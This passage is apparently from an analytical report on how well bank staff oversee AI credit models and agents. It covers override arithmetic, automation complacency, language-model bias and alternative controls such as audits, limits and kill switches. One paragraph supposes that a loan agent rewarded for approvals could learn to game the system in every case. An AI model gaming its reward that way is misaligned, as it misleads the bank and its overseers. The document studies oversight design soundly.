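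The FSB's consultation report comes close to this. It includes assessing whether overseers are effective in its list of good practices, and for AI agents it suggests investigating staff who approve everything. However, it does not require a successful test as a condition of using the system. A record of constant approval is also ambiguous, for the same reason as the refusal rate in the Schufa case, so an investigator needs cases with known answers.

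A lender's archives contain some cases in which the model was wrong, either because it recommended borrowers who then defaulted or because it recommended rejecting borrowers who got a loan anyway and repaid. Staff chose to lend to the second group, so those files may contain clues that make them easier to judge than most. The bank could remove the names and mix a small number of these old files into officers' ordinary work, together with files on which the model was right.

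Suppose the test uses 50 files with wrong recommendations and 200 with correct ones. Officers who catch 40% of errors will override about 20 of the 50, though chance could easily put the number anywhere from 13 to 27. If they wrongly override 2% of the correct recommendations, they will reverse four of the 200; if they wrongly override 10%, they will reverse 20. If the model errs on a tenth of real applications, the formula given earlier gives a gain in accuracy of 2.2 percentage points in the first case and a loss of 5 in the second. The test is small enough for one bank to run, and it distinguishes the two cases fairly clearly.

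The bank would also have to weigh the errors by their cost, and repeat the test when it changed the model, the workload or the bonus scheme. If the officers failed, it could give them more time or better information and test them again. Or it could stop presenting their review as a safeguard, automate the decision under one of the Article 22 exceptions, and assign the officers to customers who ask for a review.

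## Keeping people in the loop as AI becomes more capable

As a model improves, officers who work the same way can go from improving decisions to making them worse. If officers override 40% of a model's errors and 2% of its correct recommendations, the override formula, e·s − (1 − e)·f, gives these results for 1,000 applications.

| Model's error rate | Errors fixed | Errors created | Share of overrides that were right | Highest *f* at which officers break even |
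|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 18 | 69% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 51% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4 | 20 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 20 | 2% | 0.04% |

Overrides reduce errors only if e·s is larger than (1 − e)·f, which rearranges to

s / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for each wrong one. It is 9 when the model errs in 10% of cases, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%, so staff must become about ten times more selective each time the model's error rate falls tenfold. The officers in the table are 20 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Their overrides stop helping once the model's error rate falls below one in 21, or about 4.8%.

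The calculation assumes that officers catch the same share of errors as the model improves. That share might fall if the model first stops making the mistakes that people find obvious, or rise if the remaining mistakes are odd ones that no person would make.

### Rare but expensive errors

Review can still pay for itself at low error rates if the errors are expensive enough. Let *A* be what the bank saves when an officer fixes an error, *B* what it loses when an officer reverses a correct recommendation, and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. Review is worthwhile if

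e·s·A > (1 − e)·f·B + c

If a model recommends approving 1,000 applicants, 1% of whom would default, the officers would refuse four defaulters and about 20 good borrowers. With the earlier figures of $500 lost on a default and $100 earned on a good loan, the bank would save $2,000 and give up $1,980. It would gain $20, from which it would have to pay the officers for 1,000 reviews.

For large company payments, however, human review can be worth the cost even when nearly all the payments that staff stop are genuine. Suppose staff review 10,000 payments that a model has cleared, one of which is fraudulent. They have a 40% chance of stopping the fraud, but they also hold up 2% of the genuine payments, so about 500 of every 501 payments they stop are genuine. Each review costs $20 and each delay costs $500, for a total of about $300,000. The bank breaks even if the fraud would have cost it $750,000.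 If the fraud would have cost $5 million, review prevents $2 million in fraud losses on average.

The second result depends heavily on staff still catching 40% of frauds when they see one in 10,000 payments.

### Whether better AI makes people less attentive

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reported that by June 2026 bank leaders were worried about "automation complacency", in which workers overlook the mistakes of models that are usually right. In October, *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* (Campbell, 2026) reported further warnings that AI can reinforce bad decisions and make people in a bank think more alike.

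The most direct test of the idea comes from recruitment, not banking. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, begins with a mathematical model in which a recruiter can either accept the AI's judgment of a candidate or check the candidate herself. Checking always gives the right answer but takes effort, which the model measures as a fraction, *C*, of the value of a correct decision. The recruiter checks only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds *C*. If *C* is 0.2, she checks a candidate when the AI has a 30% chance of being wrong. She accepts its judgment when that chance is 15%, so she gets 15% of those candidates wrong.

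A recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she checks every candidate, or with a perfect one, because she doesn't need to check any. Between these extremes, a better AI makes fewer errors, but she also checks fewer candidates. Solving Dell'Acqua's equations for a pool in which half the candidates are good shows when the reduced checking outweighs the AI's improvement.

| Cost of checking (*C*) | Final errors with an AI that is right 75% of the time | Final errors with an AI that is right 85% of the time |
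|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.4 | 16.0% | 10.7% |

The better AI leads to noticeably worse decisions only when checking takes little effort, and even then the difference is small. The result also depends on people being very good at checking, so it would not apply to Jansen and colleagues' car-loan underwriters, whose own judgment was worse than the machine's.

To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI, and the rest received advice from one of three systems and knew how accurate it was. All of them practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback. In the table, the figure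 for each system is the average for recruiters without AI plus the system's estimated effect.

| Recruiters had | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| AI that was right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| AI that was right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| AI that was almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% system spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% system and followed the advice more often, but their decisions were no better. Dell'Acqua concludes that they were worse. That conclusion is based on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were, and the difference on that scale is borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The one-point difference in simple right-or-wrong decisions could easily be due to chance.

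Recruiters with the better system took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the system did not make them lazier than they would have been alone. Recruiters with the weaker system took one and a half times as long as either of the other groups.

The table also shows that overriding the system was a larger problem than inattention. Recruiters with the 85% system would have been right about 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. They were right 74% of the time, so on balance their overrides lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. Recruiters with the nearly perfect system lost even more accuracy by departing from it. Experienced recruiters lost the most, as the nearly perfect system raised their accuracy by 11 points, compared with 17 for the less experienced.

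Dell'Acqua suggests that firms may get the best joint results from people and AI by using a less accurate AI. But a bank that got the same results as this experiment would do better to buy the more accurate system, which was right in 85% of cases, and let it decide alone. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust their effort to an AI's known accuracy, but it doesn't test whether they stay alert for rare mistakes, because the two main systems were wrong in 15% and 25% of cases. No published experiment appears to have varied a credit model's accuracy in this way among bank staff.

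Staff skill may decline as well as effort. Thomas (2026) complains in *Banking has an AI blind spot* that banks are adopting AI while neglecting basic banking education for new employees, executives and directors. An officer who has never assessed a loan without a model will have trouble recognizing a bad recommendation, even if she reads the file closely.

### Soft information when AI can read and interview

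Attentive staff still need information the model doesn't have if they are to improve on its recommendations. At the Zhejiang lender, this was soft information, such as the explanation for a lawsuit. But language models can now use much of what lenders once found hard to record. A model given a transcript of the officer's meeting with the borrower would have the explanation too. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) already uses loan officers' written assessments, refined by ChatGPT, to predict default.

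In that arrangement a person still collects the information. AI may take over some of that work too, since companies already use voice agents to interview job applicants. People will probably keep an advantage longest where they have to visit a business, as BancaMia's officers did, or where a customer or supplier tells them something in confidence.

Banks were using AI to lend without much soft information before language models became common. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025), based on confidential Census Bureau data, finds that the share of US banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Banks that used AI more lent significantly more to distant small firms, about which they had less soft information. This suggests AI partly made up for the missing information, though an increase in lending doesn't show that the loans were good.

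Borrowers can use language models too, which may make anything they write less useful to lenders. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, had ChatGPT rewrite old loan requests from Prosper, a US website where individuals lent to one another. The requests dated from April 2007 to October 2008. Of these, 19,484 had become loans, and 35% of those loans defaulted. The researchers trained a model to imitate the lenders and estimated how it would respond to the rewritten requests.

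| | Lenders' estimated return |
|---|---|
| Original requests | 23.9% |
| Rewritten requests, lenders decide as before | 14.5% |
| Rewritten requests, lenders adapt | 20.6% |

The rewritten requests resembled one another more, so the text was less useful for predicting who would repay. Lenders who adapted did so mainly by relying more on hard information. These findings come from a simulation of amateur lenders from almost 20 years ago, and Cong and colleagues note that Prosper no longer uses borrowers' descriptions. Still, the result is in the same direction as that of the later microloan trial, in which evaluators made worse decisions when most of each application was machine-written.

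An officer who relied on well-written business plans has therefore lost an advantage over the model, whether or not the model can process text, but an officer who phones the borrower's main customer has probably lost much less.

### Language models in credit decisions

In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 with a basic prompt predicted loan outcomes worse than conventional machine-learning models did. Asking it to reason step by step improved its predictions, and combining it with the conventional models worked better than using it alone. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would predict loan outcomes.

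As AI models become more capable, their bias may be harder to reduce than their inaccuracy. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) had several leading commercial models assess real mortgage applications after changing the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval. A lender would not normally tell a model the applicant's race, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models would discriminate in ordinary use. But the European Commission's experiment suggests that a bank can't count on its staff to correct such a bias.

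These studies test the models alone. We should learn more about people from the trial that Su et al. registered, which gives bank loan officers an assistant built on general-purpose AI models. The plan covers 200 officers and 5,000 applications. Half the officers work without the assistant, and the rest use one of two versions. The researchers record the officer's assessment, the assistant's assessment and the final action, so they can see which advice officers ignored.

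The trial may be too small to show whether the officers were right. If officers approve 3,000 of the applications and 2% of those borrowers default, each half of the trial will have about 30 defaults. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten defaults between the halves. According to the registry, use of the assistant was due to end in September 2026 and the trial a year later.

### How far banks let AI decide

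Some designers leave the decision to a person. *CredWise* (2026), a prototype built from several AI components, estimates a borrower's risk, looks up the lender's policies and assembles the evidence into a package for the person deciding. Its tests checked whether the components produced the expected outputs, but a bank would also need to know whether the person notices when the package is wrong.

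*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Of these leaders, 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031. Most (82%) said their bank already used generative AI in decision-making, and 41% said it used AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Only 18% said they had fully working controls over AI.

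SAS and Microsoft sell AI and related services to banks, so they benefit if bankers believe rivals are moving quickly and their own controls are inadequate. The figures also don't show what the agents do. The 41% would include both an agent that gathers documents for an underwriter and one that approves loans. Supervisors' documents describe how banks should control agents but give no comparable count of the decisions agents make.

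### What people add besides accuracy

An employee can be useful even if she doesn't make decisions more accurate. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues tested this at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a model on about a million past loans to predict which would default, and it was right 73% of the time.

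In September 2021, 27 of the bank's staff each made recommendations on ten loans before and after seeing the model's risk estimate. They had the final say, and they earned €10 for a correct recommendation if the researchers drew it for payment. Their final recommendations matched the model's in 70% of cases and were on average three percentage points less accurate than the model alone. That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few bankers, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of two.

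The researchers then recruited 137 customers at two branches. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice and decided again. The customers knew that some of them would be chosen by a draw and paid according to their results. The researchers told one group that the advice came from AI, and another that it came from a banker working with AI. A third group got the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker.

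Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker working with AI than advice from AI alone. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and not significant for safer ones. Hiding the AI's role made no significant difference, so the combination of banker and AI doesn't seem to have impressed customers. A follow-up online experiment with 100 people suggested that a banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice but didn't make them think it was more accurate.

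Yang and colleagues estimate that these customers' payoffs were 45% higher, but they used a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to investments that pay almost nothing. If eight customers in 100 kept their €100 instead of losing it all, the average payoff would rise by €8, and this scale would show an increase of about 45%.

The advice was right on seven of the ten loans, whether it came from the AI alone or from bankers working with it, so following it usually helped. But the comfort of having a banker involved would also make customers more likely to follow bad advice, as Yang and colleagues warn. A bank that adds a banker's name to an AI's recommendation has a duty to ensure that the recommendation deserves the extra trust.

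Personal contact can also help after a borrower misses a payment. In *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025), late borrowers who spoke with a randomly assigned bank agent were significantly more likely to sort out the debt and less likely to fall behind again. The likeability of the agent's voice also made a difference. These results are a reason to have employees talk to customers, which they can do without approving an AI's decisions. A bank could automate its approvals and use the time saved for the phone calls.

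### From scores to agents

Nearly all the evidence on overrides concerns models that produce one number or recommendation per case. Reviewing an AI agent is a different task, and there are at least four reasons not to assume that employees will do it equally well.

AI agents become harder to oversee as they take on tasks with more steps. An agent handling a loan application might request documents, extract figures, check them against other records, apply the bank's policy and write to the customer. If it takes 50 steps and gets each right 99% of the time, it will complete only about 61% of cases without an error, unless it notices and corrects its own mistakes. An employee who sees only the final recommendation may have no sign that an earlier step went wrong. Reviewing each step would not solve the problem either, because an employee who wrongly objected to 2% of correct steps would interrupt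 about 64% of flawless cases at least once.

The agent also influences what the reviewer knows. A credit score comes with a file that somebody else compiled, so an officer can compare the two. An agent may select the documents, summarize them and generate a justification for its conclusion. A reviewer who reads only the summary, even a long one, is like the microloan evaluators who had little information to check explanations against. The reviewer needs the original documents, including those the agent left out.

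An agent that a bank rewards for completed loans, or for winning its reviewers' approval, could learn to game the system, as the European bank's loan officers did by re-entering applicants' details, and it could do so in every case. Galletti (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an unexpected step towards an assigned goal can create weaknesses that are hard to spot at the time and that grow as the agent keeps working. A bank should therefore record everything its agents attempt.

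Many agents can make the same mistake at once. A 1% error rate is much more dangerous if all the errors fall in the same week on the same kind of borrower. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) simulated a credit market for 15 rounds, with borrowers run by three families of small language models. When every borrower saw the same three actions in the same order, the market's debt shifted towards the first action listed, although the order did not affect what the actions would earn. Loan officers have biases too, but a hundred officers are unlikely to share one as exactly as a hundred copies of an agent would.

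### Alternatives to approving every case

In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) poses questions about how much to delegate, what an error would cost and who can intervene. A bank could have an employee approve every case, or it could instead audit a random sample, review only large transactions or review only unusual ones.

The table compares these options for an AI that makes 10,000 loan decisions a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewers take ten minutes per case and again override 40% of errors and 2% of correct decisions. Auditors spend an hour on each case and get it right. The example also assumes that 300 decisions exceed a limit of $20,000 and a further check picks out 500 unusual cases containing half of all the errors.

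| Control | Cases examined | Hours | Errors fixed | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | 10,000 | 1,667 | 40 | 198 |
| Random audit | 200 | 200 | 2 | 0 |
| Approval above $20,000 | 300 | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| Review of unusual cases | 500 | 83 | 20 | 9 |

Under these assumptions, approving every case takes the most time and does the most harm. Individual approval makes more sense for actions that are expensive and hard to undo, such as the large payments described earlier.

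The random audit shows the bank how often the AI is wrong, though it fixes almost nothing directly. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the auditors would find about ten errors instead of two, and the bank could look for the cause. An auditor with an hour can also read the record of an agent's steps, which a reviewer can't do in ten minutes. In lending, an auditor can see that the AI misread a payslip but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Audits would also be slow to reveal a sudden change in the economy like the one in 2020, since defaults take months to appear.

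A limit on amounts works even if nobody can recognize an error. The reviewers in the table introduce slightly more errors than they correct, but no single mistake below the limit can cost more than $20,000. The bank has to watch for decisions that cluster just under the limit, as the car-loan underwriters' loans did below 125% of the car's value. It also needs a limit on the total for each customer and each day, or an agent could make five $19,000 payments without approval, even though a single $95,000 payment would have needed it.

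Reviewing unusual cases does best in the table because the error rate on those cases is 10%, the level at which these officers are useful. This depends on how the bank finds the cases. If the AI flags only those where its confidence score is low, its high-confidence mistakes will go through without review, so the bank needs a separate check, preferably from a system unlikely to share the same faults. It also needs evidence that its staff are good at unusual cases, given how the car-loan underwriters did on complex loans.

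The controls cover different weaknesses, so a bank can combine them. In the example, auditing the sample and reviewing the large and unusual cases would take about 330 hours a month, a fifth of the time needed to approve everything. The audit would be of little use, though, unless somebody had the power to stop the AI when auditors found a problem. In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 42% of banks had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses its preset limits.
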